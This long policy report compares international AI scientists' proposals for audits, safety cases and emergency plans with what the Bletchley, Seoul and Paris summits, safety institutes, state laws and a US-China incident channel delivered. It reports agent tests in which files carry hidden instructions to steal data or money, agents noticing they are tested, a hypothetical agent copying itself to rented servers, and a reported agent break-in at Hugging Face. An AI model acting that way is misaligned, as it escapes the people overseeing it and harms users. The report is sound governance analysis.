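The scientists called for independent testing at each of their first three meetings, in more detail each time. At Oxford, they wanted governments to require outside audits of frontier developers' information security and the safety of their models. According to the IDAIS statement from that meeting, developers should also have to give the authorities predictions of how their systems would behave in outside tests and after release. Comparing these predictions with the results would be a useful check, because a company whose predictions keep failing evidently does not understand its own model.

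In Beijing, the scientists said in the IDAIS statement that developers should bear the burden of proof, which they could meet with rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. The scientists also wanted an international audit of each country's regulations, with access to world markets depending on the result.

By the Venice meeting in September 2024, governments had held two summits and founded several AI safety institutes. The scientists called these efforts "laudable" but wrote that states "must go further". IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) proposed a Safety Assurance Framework that combined thresholds, audits and the burden of proof in one procedure.

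The main document in this procedure is a safety case, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. Safety cases are common in nuclear power and aviation. Typically the developer writes one before a major decision, an independent third party reviews it, and the company's board or a regulator uses it to decide. The Venice scientists set the demanding standard of a "quantitative analysis" that would convince the scientific community. They considered testing insufficient for advanced systems because it gives only a coarse picture of a model.

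### How a model would pass through the Venice framework

Suppose a company is training a model that knows much more biology than its predecessor. In a country that had adopted the framework in full, the model would go through these steps:

1. The country has an early-warning threshold for biology, a level of capability at which a model may be close to crossing the red line on weapons. The company tests the model regularly to see whether it has reached that level.
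2. Before release, independent auditors check the company's claims. They have access to its staff, systems and records. If the model is below the threshold, limited testing is enough.
3. If the model is above the threshold, the company must write a high-confidence safety case. This might estimate how often the safeguards would fail against a determined attacker. For a sufficiently advanced model, it also covers the company's own incentives and who is accountable for mistakes.
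4. Independent experts review the safety case. The state can forbid further training or release until they approve it.
5. After release, automated checks continue to assess the model's behaviour, a central database collects incidents, and the authorities receive reports when critical systems start to use the model. If someone runs it in conditions that the safety case did not cover, it shuts down safely.
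6. Other states recognise the framework as equivalent to their own, so the company would presumably not have to start again in each country.

The fourth step gives the framework most of its force, but the scientists were less firm about it than about the others. They wrote that states "should mandate" regular testing with independent audits, but only that states "could require" experts to approve a safety case. The weaker wording may have been a compromise among the signatories. At Oxford they had expected developers to satisfy regulators.

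For the third step, it is unclear how a developer could write a convincing quantitative case for a very advanced AI system, since the scientists admitted in the same statement that nobody had yet developed the science needed to control one. The framework, if applied strictly, could stop the most advanced models until that science existed. The scientists proposed international funds for safety and verification research to close the gap, but few governments were likely to accept a long wait.

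### What governments agreed at Bletchley and Seoul

The Bletchley statement on safety testing came two days after the Oxford statement. Ten countries, the European Union and ten companies took part in the session, and the UK government, as chair, recorded the outcome. Governments recognised "their increasing role for seeing that external evaluations are undertaken", both before and after a model's release. They planned to share the results with other countries where the model would be used, if they could do so safely. Britain launched its AI Safety Institute as a first contribution.

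In its press release that day, the UK government (2023) called this a "ground-breaking plan". The plan covered outside testing before release, the subject of the Oxford demand. But no company had to accept a test, and developers remained responsible for devising and running their own. This weakened both the demand for audits and the burden of proof, since developers did not have to convince anyone.

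At Seoul, the same ten countries and the EU, this time without the companies, attached a Statement of Intent on safety science to the leaders' declaration. Its wording is tentative. In the Australian Government's copy, the leaders "commend" the creation of safety institutes and list steps that cooperation "may include", such as sharing information about models and creating tests together. Their most concrete idea was a "shared ambition to develop an international network".

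The Statement of Intent describes the institutes' work as advancing safety for "commercially and publicly available AI systems". Read literally, this phrase excludes unreleased models. The leaders did not repeat the promise of testing before release, but they acknowledged the Bletchley testing statement, so they probably did not mean to abandon such testing.

On the second day in Seoul, ministers from 27 countries and the EU recognised their "increasing role in promoting credible external evaluations" of models that could pose severe risks. Promoting evaluations is a weaker commitment than ensuring they happen, and the ministers did not specify that testing should come before release. The promise had weakened as more governments joined it. Both Seoul texts contain a weaker version of the audits the scientists asked for. The ministers reaffirmed developers' responsibility for safety, which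 is a weak version of placing the burden of proof on them, but the Statement of Intent does not mention developers' duties.

### A network of technical bodies

The network began work in San Francisco in November 2024, two months after the Venice meeting. Its ten members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya was the only member that had not adopted the Statement of Intent. Germany and Italy had adopted it but took part only through the EU.

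In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) describes its members as "technical organisations" and sets four priorities: research, testing, shared guidance and the inclusion of more countries. The members "plan" to work on each, but qualify all four with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate". They do not mention audits, safety cases or approval before release. Shared approaches to interpreting tests could eventually help countries recognise each other's results, but most members had no approval procedure for the others to recognise.

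The American hosts gave more detail about the launch in a fact sheet from NIST, the US government's standards agency. NIST housed the American institute, which became the network's first chair. Members agreed that risk assessments should be transparent and reproducible, among other things. Governments and foundations also promised more than $11 million for research on "synthetic content" such as fake images. This is a real problem, but very different from the dangers covered by the Beijing red lines.

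### Three joint tests

The network's first joint test was ready for the San Francisco meeting. According to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B on school mathematics, reading comprehension and questions in 14 languages. They wanted to find out whether three governments could run the same test and get the same result. They knew that at least two of the tests were probably too easy to be very informative about the model.

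At first, the three institutes' results on the mathematics test differed by more than five points, with Singapore measuring 89.9 per cent. After the teams compared their code, they traced the differences to how they extracted the model's answers and how much text they let it write. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2 per cent, close to the American 96.4 and the British 94.8. On reading comprehension, the American institute scored the model at 82.7 per cent and the British one at 73.3, because the Americans had written more detailed instructions and prompted the model to reason step by step. Under the Venice framework, differences of this size could put a model above or below a threshold depending on who tested it.

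The second exercise tested whether models that follow safety rules in English also follow them in other languages. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led it, with six other members, according to the Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The United States is not on the list of participants.

The third exercise was the most ambitious and also lacked American participants. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. Half of the exercise covered cybersecurity. The other half covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with 156 tasks in each of nine languages. In some of these tasks, the user asked the agent to do something harmful. In others, the user's request was innocent, but a file the agent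 had to read contained hidden instructions to steal data or money.

The better of the two agents passed about 46 per cent of the fraud and leak tasks on average, and the other about 23 per cent. In the second exercise, which used conversations, models had scored about 99 per cent in the best categories. The comparison is rough because the models and topics differed. An agent could also fail by refusing a harmless request or being unable to use its tools, so the low scores partly reflect incompetence. Some agents also detected that they were in a simulation.

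The institutes also asked two AI models to grade the agents. The AI graders disagreed with human graders in 15 to 41 per cent of cases, depending on the model and language, and were usually more lenient. In one task the agent had to move money out of stolen accounts, and the AI graders classified the request as harmless. The automatic monitoring of released models proposed in the Venice plan may therefore miss problems that a person would notice.

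Seah and colleagues call the agents "Model A" and "Model B" and explain that the aim was to improve testing methods, not to measure the models. This makes sense for a scientific exercise, but an audit must name the product it covers, and neither the public nor a regulator could use these results to hold a developer responsible. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Testing AI agents for data leakage risks in realistic tasks* describes a follow-up that used more realistic tools and tasks, again partly to learn how to run joint tests.

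### The institutes drop "safety" from their names

Britain's AI Safety Institute is now the AI Security Institute, and its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). President Trump's AI Action Plan gave CAISI the task of working with leading American developers, according to NIST. The international network of these institutes also changed its name in December 2025, to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The network kept the same ten members, including the United States, and Britain became its coordinator.

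The new name changed less than it might seem to, because it fits the work the network had been doing since its first exercise. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out points of agreement that the members listed early in 2026. They agreed, for instance, that evaluators should state their purpose beforehand and publish enough for others to repeat the work. The members had not settled how much to disclose when someone might learn from the test itself how to do harm.

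They met again in Seoul later in 2026 and completed their first guidance document. It explains to outside evaluators how to choose tests, make results comparable and draw out a model's full abilities. The next guidance will focus on agents, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The auditors the scientists wanted would need such guidance, but a developer can still decline to be audited.

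National institutes have gone further than the network. In 2024 the American institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to new models before and after release, as Campus Technology's *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute Announces Research Collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024) reported. It also ran a pre-release test with the British institute. By May 2026, more than ten agencies had participants in a separate American taskforce on national security testing, according to NIST.

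The table compares this public testing with what the scientists asked for in Venice.

| | Venice framework | Institutes and their network |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsion | States require testing, audits and, above a threshold, a safety case | Mostly voluntary agreements with companies |
| Access before release | Auditors can see staff, systems and records | Some national institutes test models early; the network has no right of access |
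| Publication | Audits should provide transparency, but the scientists set no detailed rules | The network publishes its methods and results, sometimes without naming the models |
| Power to block a release | States could make release depend on experts' approval | The network has none |
| China | Chinese scientists signed the proposal, which calls for recognition between states | Not a member |

The EU is a partial exception to the lack of power to compel. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI risk thresholds* notes that the EU's AI Office is responsible for enforcing the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. That authority comes from European law and does not extend to the other members of the network.

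China's absence is the hardest gap to close with better test methods. A Chinese company can publish an open model that people in all ten member countries can download, whether or not anyone has tested it to a standard those countries accept. Chinese and Western scientists had proposed mutual recognition to deal with this, but governments built a network that does not include Chinese regulators.

### Evaluators inside the companies

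On 29 September 2026, six American AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, 2026). The commitments included independent audits (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026).

The break-in at Hugging Face that summer had already exposed a weakness in the usual approach, in which outsiders examined a finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development. A model can also do harm while only the company's staff are using it, and the risk depends partly on the company's monitoring and procedures. Apollo tests models for deceptive behaviour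 and hoped to provide embedded evaluators itself, so it had an interest in the conclusion. But the argument is sound, and it supports the Venice scientists' demand for access to staff and records as well as to the model.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes closest to the independent testing that the scientists asked for. On 15 October, Anthropic announced "employee-like access" for a METR team in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools. Anthropic cannot veto their reports (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require them to remove some sensitive information (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

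METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it wanted to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Readers therefore know what kind of evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgement of it. Under the Venice framework, by contrast, independent experts could examine a company's safety case on behalf of a state that had the power to act on their findings.

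OpenAI's scheme is more limited. On 16 November the company announced that four research organisations, METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire, would be "embedded assessors". Under the terms in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, they publish their own findings, but the company can redact confidential material and ask for delays. Six people from Apollo will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine the controls on them, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation, as it explains in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

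In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None of the four can read the internal messages in which staff discuss their work. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which could easily discourage someone with a serious concern.

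OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment. It also said that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors and that they can ask to speak to more people. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of organisations, especially since OpenAI invited them voluntarily, but concluded that the scheme falls short of Altman's promise. However, Apollo secured the right to describe publicly the conditions and limits of its work, so outsiders can judge how far to trust its findings.

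Neither company has given its evaluators the power to stop a release. The six companies in the White House accord have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). They have set January deadlines for their control standards, so they will choose auditors before those standards are due.

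## Did plans for AI emergencies reach any summit text?

The summit texts contain almost nothing about AI emergencies. At Seoul, leaders listed "the monitoring of AI harms and safety incidents" among the steps their countries might take together. No summit text contains a contingency plan, obliges governments to warn each other or sets up a body to organise a joint response. Outside the summits, European and Californian law now requires developers to report serious incidents, and in September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents.

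### What the scientists proposed in Venice

The audits and safety cases in the Venice statement were meant to prevent the release of dangerous models. The scientists also wanted governments to be ready in case those precautions failed. They wrote that catastrophic risks "could arrive at any time", and that states should agree on preparations however long advanced AI takes to develop. People who disagree about when very powerful systems will arrive can therefore support the same plan.

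IDAIS called this part of the statement "Emergency Preparedness Agreements and Institutions". As a first step, each state would give a national authority the power to detect and respond to AI incidents on its own territory. These authorities would then write a global contingency plan together. They would also commit to incident reporting, model registration and tripwires.

The scientists did not define "tripwire", which usually means a measurable sign, agreed in advance, that triggers a set response. The statement's early-warning thresholds are similar, but they determine how much proof a developer must provide before going ahead. A tripwire could also go off later, in a model that had already passed its safety review.

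An international body would bring the national authorities together and make sure every state adopted a minimum set of measures. Over time it could set standards for checking compliance, and countries could bar those that fell short from their markets. The body would also help audit national safety regulations. The version Gardels printed refers to "eventual auditing", so the signatories may have hesitated over how soon this should begin.

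### How the plan would handle an escaped agent

In a hypothetical case, a Canadian company uses an AI agent to manage its computer systems, and the agent copies itself onto rented servers in Japan and Brazil without anyone's approval. The authorities in all three countries have already agreed that a copy of a frontier model running on a machine that no person authorised counts as a tripwire. The company has registered the model, so the Canadian authority knows whom to call.

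The company's engineers notice the first sign, a series of unexplained payments to two hosting firms. They report it to the Canadian authority, which confirms that the agent has crossed the tripwire. The authority then orders the agreed response. The company must suspend the agent, close its accounts and preserve its records.

Canadian officials have no power over servers abroad, so they warn their counterparts in Japan and Brazil through contacts that the international body maintains. Authorities there order local hosting firms to isolate the machines. If more copies turn up elsewhere, all the authorities follow the global contingency plan, which sets out who leads, what to tell the public and how a country can ask for help. Afterwards, experts and officials work out what went wrong and update the list of recommended practices. The international body checks that states adopt the changes.

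The Venice statement supplies the institutions in this example but few of the procedures. It sets no deadline for reporting an incident and does not specify who decides when two authorities disagree. The international body has no emergency powers, so national authorities and companies would have to stop the agent themselves. An agent can copy itself much faster than officials in three countries can arrange a call, so some tripwires would probably need to trigger an automatic shutdown.

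The plan would work less well for an open model, whose parameters anyone can download. Suspending the developer's copy would not stop the other copies, and nobody would have a complete list of the people running them.

### What the summit texts contain

The scientists had asked for parts of this plan before Venice. At Oxford in October 2023, they asked governments to track AI incidents and to cooperate so that they could quickly shut down a system and all its copies if it crossed a red line. The Bletchley Declaration mentions neither request.

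The closest equivalent is in paragraph 2.4 of the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which lists monitoring incidents among the steps that cooperation "may include". The signatories wanted these steps to improve scientific understanding of AI safety, and they did not promise to report an incident, warn anyone or respond. A government could "monitor" incidents by collecting newspaper articles. Such monitoring is a weakened version of the tracking that the scientists requested at Oxford. Digitalisation World's *Global leaders agree to launch international network of AI Safety Institutes* made the plan sound firmer by reporting that the cooperation "will include" monitoring.

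Two passages in the Seoul Declaration are also relevant. In the copy published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the leaders supported efforts to create or expand AI safety institutes and other institutions, "including supervisory bodies". A supervisory body could become the kind of national authority the scientists wanted, but the leaders supported only efforts already under way. They also supported the G7's code of conduct, which asks companies to work towards reporting incidents, so incident reporting entered the declaration indirectly, as a voluntary practice.

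The risk thresholds that companies promised at Seoul are the closest to tripwires, because a company is supposed to carry out a planned response when a model reaches one. But they too are a weakened version, because other countries would not necessarily learn that a model had reached a company's threshold.

Paris was the first summit that could have responded to the full Venice proposal, which the scientists had published five months earlier. The Paris final statement has no provision for AI incidents, tripwires or contingency plans. The Bletchley and Seoul texts also lack a global contingency plan.

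### Could the network of institutes do the job?

The international network of AI safety institutes is the only body to come out of the summits that resembles the one proposed in Venice. The leaders in Seoul had included incident monitoring on their list, but it is not among the priorities in the network's mission statement.

| Function of the Venice body | Network's published mandate |
|---|---|
| Bring national AI safety authorities together | Brings together "technical organisations", most of which cannot regulate companies |
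| Help to develop and audit national regulations | Shared approaches to interpreting tests |
| Ensure that states adopt registration, disclosure and tripwires | Nothing |
| Support incident reporting and contingency plans | Nothing |
| Keep a list of verified safety practices up to date | Common best practices for testing |
| Later, set verification standards backed by penalties | Nothing |

In the example of the escaped agent, Canada and Japan are members of the network but Brazil is not. The Canadian institute could describe the agent's behaviour to its Japanese colleagues, who might well recognise it from their own tests. Neither institute could order a hosting firm to disconnect a server. The Brazilian authorities would have to learn of the problem some other way.

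The network could still support an emergency system through its work on common testing methods. A tripwire is useful only if countries agree on whether a model has crossed it, and the institutes' first joint test showed how easily two teams can get different scores from the same model. Common methods would make false alarms and missed alarms less likely. To do more than this, the network would need a new mandate, and most of its members would need new legal powers at home.

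### The agreements that followed Chernobyl

Governments have written emergency agreements of this kind before, for nuclear accidents. A reactor at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government did not warn its neighbours. Two days later, radiation set off alarms at a nuclear power station in Sweden. The Soviet government acknowledged the accident that evening.

Five months after the explosion, governments adopted two conventions in Vienna, one on early notification and the other on assistance. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *International framework*, they are the main legal instruments for nuclear emergencies and place specific obligations on the IAEA and the states that join. The notification convention entered into force a month after it was adopted and now has 136 parties, including several international organisations, according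 to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*.

The *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), reproduced by the Centre for International Law, settles most of the questions that the Venice scientists left open. It applies when an accident releases radioactive material, or is likely to, and the release could cross a border and matter for another country's radiological safety. The state concerned must then notify the IAEA and the countries that may be affected "forthwith". It must give the time, place and nature of the accident, and follow up with details such as the probable cause, the weather and the protective measures it has taken. Each state names a contact point available around the clock, and the IAEA passes the information on.

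Under the assistance convention, a country can ask any other party, or the IAEA, for help. A state that receives a request must quickly decide whether it can provide any. States tell the IAEA in advance which experts and equipment they could send. The country that asked for help normally directs the work on its own territory.

These duties are modest. Neither convention sets penalties for a government that does not report an accident, and the state where the accident happens first judges whether it could matter to other countries. Reporting accidents with nuclear weapons is voluntary. But the conventions are far more specific than anything in the summit texts, and they bind the states that have joined them.

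AI would be harder to cover. Sweden discovered the Chernobyl accident by measuring radiation that had drifted across its border. An AI system that deceived its developer might leave no trace abroad, so a government could hide the incident more easily. An honest report might also reveal a security weakness or show rivals how capable a model is. These problems may be why the Venice scientists combined their emergency plan with research on ways for states to verify each other's claims. The negotiators in 1986 could also build on the IAEA, which was almost 30 years old.

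The scientists wanted governments to act before a disaster, but the nuclear conventions came after Chernobyl. By the Paris summit, no AI accident had alarmed governments as Chernobyl had. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026 was a real loss-of-control incident, though far less serious than Chernobyl. The United States and China agreed on their incident channel within months of the break-in. The two governments' published passages on the channel do not mention it, and its influence on them is uncertain.

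### Reporting duties in law

By late 2026, the main legal duties to report AI incidents applied to companies. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The accompanying code of practice sets deadlines for these reports, and California and New York have set their own.

| Rules | Who receives the report | Deadline for a first report |
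|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities | Two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; five for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm |
| California's Senate Bill 53 | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act | The state | 72 hours |

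Under the European code, a cybersecurity breach includes a model copying its own parameters out of the company's control. If the Canadian company in the example had signed the code and sold its model in Europe, it would have five days to report the breach. That deadline is soon enough for regulators to learn from the incident but probably too late for them to help contain it.

California's definition is narrower in that loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the escaped agent has hurt nobody. The company might still have to report it under another clause, which covers models that deceive their developers in a way that substantially increases the risk of a catastrophe. A tripwire should go off before anyone is injured, so California's reporting duty works only partly as one.

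These laws include much of what the scientists wanted from incident reporting within a country, but not the international part of the plan. They do not require a European or Californian official who receives a report to warn Japan or Brazil.

The OECD has worked on making different countries' reports of AI incidents and hazards comparable. It defines an incident as a case where an AI system has caused harm, and a hazard as one where it plausibly could. It also runs a database of incidents drawn from news reports. In February 2025, the month of the Paris summit, it published a voluntary common reporting framework with 29 criteria. The framework would help authorities understand each other's reports, but it gives them no incentive to send any.

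### The channel between the United States and China

In September 2026 the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, took up part of the international plan. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, proposed an incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). The proposal left out American controls on chip exports, the subject most likely to have stalled it.

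China accepted within days, during President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists an AI dialogue and "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" as the seventh of eight results. The two armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. The White House's version, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is nearly identical but refers to "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI.

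In both versions, the governments "agree" to establish the channel. That verb is stronger than any the summit texts use about incidents, and it is clear who must act. The agreement also includes China, which is not part of the network of institutes. Bessent described the channel in November as a direct way for the two countries to alert each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected them to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release.

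However, the agreement specifies much less than the nuclear conventions do. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out on 17 November that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The governments' published wording does not define an incident or set a deadline. In the example, Canada, Japan and Brazil would be outside the arrangement.

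Some American politicians want a more formal system. In October, Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate's commerce committee, proposed a secure line to Beijing modelled on the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. IANS's *US senator proposes AI crisis hotline with China* (2026) reports that it would cover major malfunctions and loss of control over autonomous systems. Her plan would also introduce compulsory safety standards and the reporting of serious failures within the United States.

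In a speech in Shanghai in July 2026, Chinese leader Xi Jinping called for early warning, technical monitoring of risks and emergency response mechanisms for AI, according to DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*.

Trump has been less consistent. He agreed to the alert system in September but said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. When he met Xi again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). This is weak evidence of a new commitment, since a headline phrase does not show what either country must do. On the same day, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules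 as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). A channel between two governments is compatible with Trump's position, but the global contingency plan and international body proposed in Venice would be much harder for him to accept.

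## Did the scientists' statements come early enough to influence the texts?

The Beijing and Venice statements came early enough to influence the summit texts, but the Oxford statement did not. EU governments had the final wording of the Bletchley Declaration six days before the scientists released the Oxford statement, so the scientists could have influenced the declaration only through private contact. The Beijing statement had been public for more than seven weeks when EU governments discussed drafts of the Seoul texts. The Venice statement had been public for four months when they discussed drafts for Paris, so lack of time cannot explain why its emergency plan is missing from the Paris statement.

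### The calendar

| Date | Scientists | Governments |
|---|---|---|
| 4 September 2023 | | Britain publishes its objectives for Bletchley |
| 16 October | | Date of the draft declaration that Britain circulates |
| 18–20 October | Oxford meeting | |
| 24 October | *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* | |
| 25 October | | Final text of the Bletchley Declaration reaches EU governments |
| 31 October | Oxford statement released | |
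| 1–2 November | | Bletchley summit |
| 10–11 March 2024 | Beijing meeting | |
| 17 March | Organisers announce the Beijing statement | |
| 8 May | | EU governments discuss drafts of the Seoul texts |
| 13 May | | Final Seoul texts reach EU governments |
| 20 May | *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, in *Science* | |
| 21–22 May | | Seoul summit |
| 8 September | Venice meeting ends | |
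| 15 September | Organisers announce the Venice statement | |
| 20–21 November | | Network of AI safety institutes meets in San Francisco |
| 14, 21 and 31 January 2025 | | EU governments discuss drafts of the Paris statement |
| 4 February | | Final Paris text reaches EU governments |
| 10–11 February | | Paris summit |

Sources give different dates for the Oxford meeting. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* gives 31 October, but the statement came out that day, and that day's press release places the meeting "earlier this month". The dates in the table come from *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) by ITU, the UN agency for telecommunications.

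The two papers in the table are not IDAIS statements, but their authors include all four IDAIS founders, as well as Geoffrey Hinton, Gillian Hadfield and Xue Lan. The first called for AI companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use, and for governments to prepare to license or pause the most capable models. The *Science* version called for government rules that would tighten automatically as AI reached set levels of capability, and for developers to make safety cases.

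### How officials draft a summit text

Officials finish most of a summit declaration before the leaders arrive. The host government writes a draft and sends it to the governments it has invited. Officials in each capital propose changes, and the host tries to reconcile them in a new draft, sometimes repeating this several times. The host then settles the text days or weeks before the summit so that ministers at home can approve it. Any substantive change after that would mean going back to every government.

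The European Union has the clearest records. The European Commission negotiates summit texts on the EU's behalf but needs approval from the Council, where the governments of the 27 member states decide. The Council's records therefore show when those governments saw each text.

For Bletchley, British officials met the 25 October deadline that Milligan and Deutsch had reported. A document in the Council of the European Union's *Commission's intention to coordinate the Member States’ positions* (2023) file bears that date and the words "Final version of the communiqué". Two days later the member states' ambassadors put the text to a written vote. Governments could attach their own statements but could only answer yes or no on the text, according to the Council of the European Union's *WRITTEN PROCEDURE to approve the negotiations and endorse the communiqué* (2023). All had voted in favour by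 5 p.m. on 30 October, the day before the scientists released their statement.

The process for Seoul was more rushed. The EU normally approves a non-binding text in two steps, first allowing the Commission to negotiate and then endorsing the result. According to the Council of the European Union, the EU combined the two steps this time because the organisers had told it late that there would be texts for governments to sign. The final versions still reflected member states' written comments on the drafts, so governments could evidently change the wording less than two weeks before the summit.

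There was more time to comment on the Paris statement. The Council of the European Union authorised negotiations on 2 December 2024, and member states discussed drafts at three meetings in January, according to its *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence for People* (2025). Austria's written comments are dated 31 January, the day of the last meeting. Member states approved the text on the evening of 6 February, after two extensions to the final vote, according to the Council's *END OF WRITTEN PROCEDURE* (2025).

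Journalists also obtained the Paris drafts. In the week before the summit, Transformer's *Leaked* printed in full a draft dated 30 January. That draft is almost identical to the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), dated 7 February. The later text has a different sentence on existing efforts to govern AI and a new footnote limiting the statement to civilian uses. Negotiators had made larger changes before 30 January. For instance, they changed a promise to monitor the voluntary commitments from earlier summits, which had appeared in an early draft seen by MLex.

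The Council's records do not show when the hosts began writing or whether they consulted close partners first. The best time to influence a text is probably before the host sends out its first draft, because dozens of governments can object to any new idea proposed after that. For Bletchley, that meant before 16 October 2023, and the Oxford scientists had not yet met by then.

### Which statements could have reached the drafters?

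The next table shows how much time there was for each scientist text to influence the summit texts. The last column matters most, because a statement published after the wording was final could hardly have changed it.

| Scientist text and event | From end of meeting to event | From publication to event | Publication compared with final text reaching EU governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford statement, Bletchley | 12 days | 1 day | 6 days after |
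| *Managing AI Risks*, Bletchley | No meeting | 8 days | 1 day before |
| Beijing statement, Seoul | 71 days | 65 days | 57 days before |
| *Science* paper, Seoul | No meeting | 1 day | 7 days after |
| Venice statement, San Francisco | 73 days | 66 days | Unknown |
| Venice statement, Paris | 155 days | 148 days | 142 days before |

**Oxford.** The scientists took 11 days to release their first statement, compared with six days after Beijing and seven after Venice. If they had taken six or seven days, it would have come out on 26 or 27 October, still just too late to influence the declaration. The press release from the Center for Human-Compatible AI begins "Ahead of the highly anticipated AI Safety Summit" and gives a press contact, so the organisers presumably wanted to reach journalists covering the summit, and perhaps the summit's delegates.

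The only remaining route for influence is private contact. Bloomberg published passages of the British draft on the second day of the Oxford meeting, so participants could have discussed the wording and passed comments to officials in the five days after the meeting. *Managing AI Risks* was public by then, but one day was very little time for an official to take up a new proposal and persuade other governments to accept it.

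However, the UK government published the chair's summary of Bletchley two days after the Oxford statement. The summary includes a suggestion about developers proving that a model is safe. Someone at the summit could have taken this from the scientists, although the idea was already in circulation.

The drafters of the Seoul texts could easily have read the Beijing statement. The Financial Times covered it the week after the meeting, according to Slashdot's *Chinese and Western Scientists Identify 'Red Lines' on AI Risks*. The *Science* paper came out on the eve of the summit, which was too late to influence the Seoul texts but better for attracting press attention. However, an earlier version had been published almost seven months before, so officials had had plenty of time to consider its main ideas.

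The scientists may also have had a private route to the British government, which co-hosted the Seoul summit. AI Safety in China, a newsletter from Concordia AI, reported that "UK government officials" were among the 24 people who signed in Beijing. The organisers' list also has 24 names, but gives none of them a British government post. Some titles on the list date from after the meeting, such as Hinton's Nobel prize, which he won seven months later, so one of the signatories could have held a government post at the time. This is still thin evidence of a channel to the people writing the Seoul texts.

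The scientists' best-documented private contact was with senior Chinese officials, who were poorly placed to influence the Seoul texts because China signed none of them. The officials were enthusiastic about the red lines the scientists presented, but this did not quickly change what China said in public. Wu Zhaohui, the vice minister who had represented China at Bletchley, gave a speech on AI governance 13 days after the meeting. He warned that AI could threaten humanity's common interests but, according to AI Safety in China, announced no new official positions.

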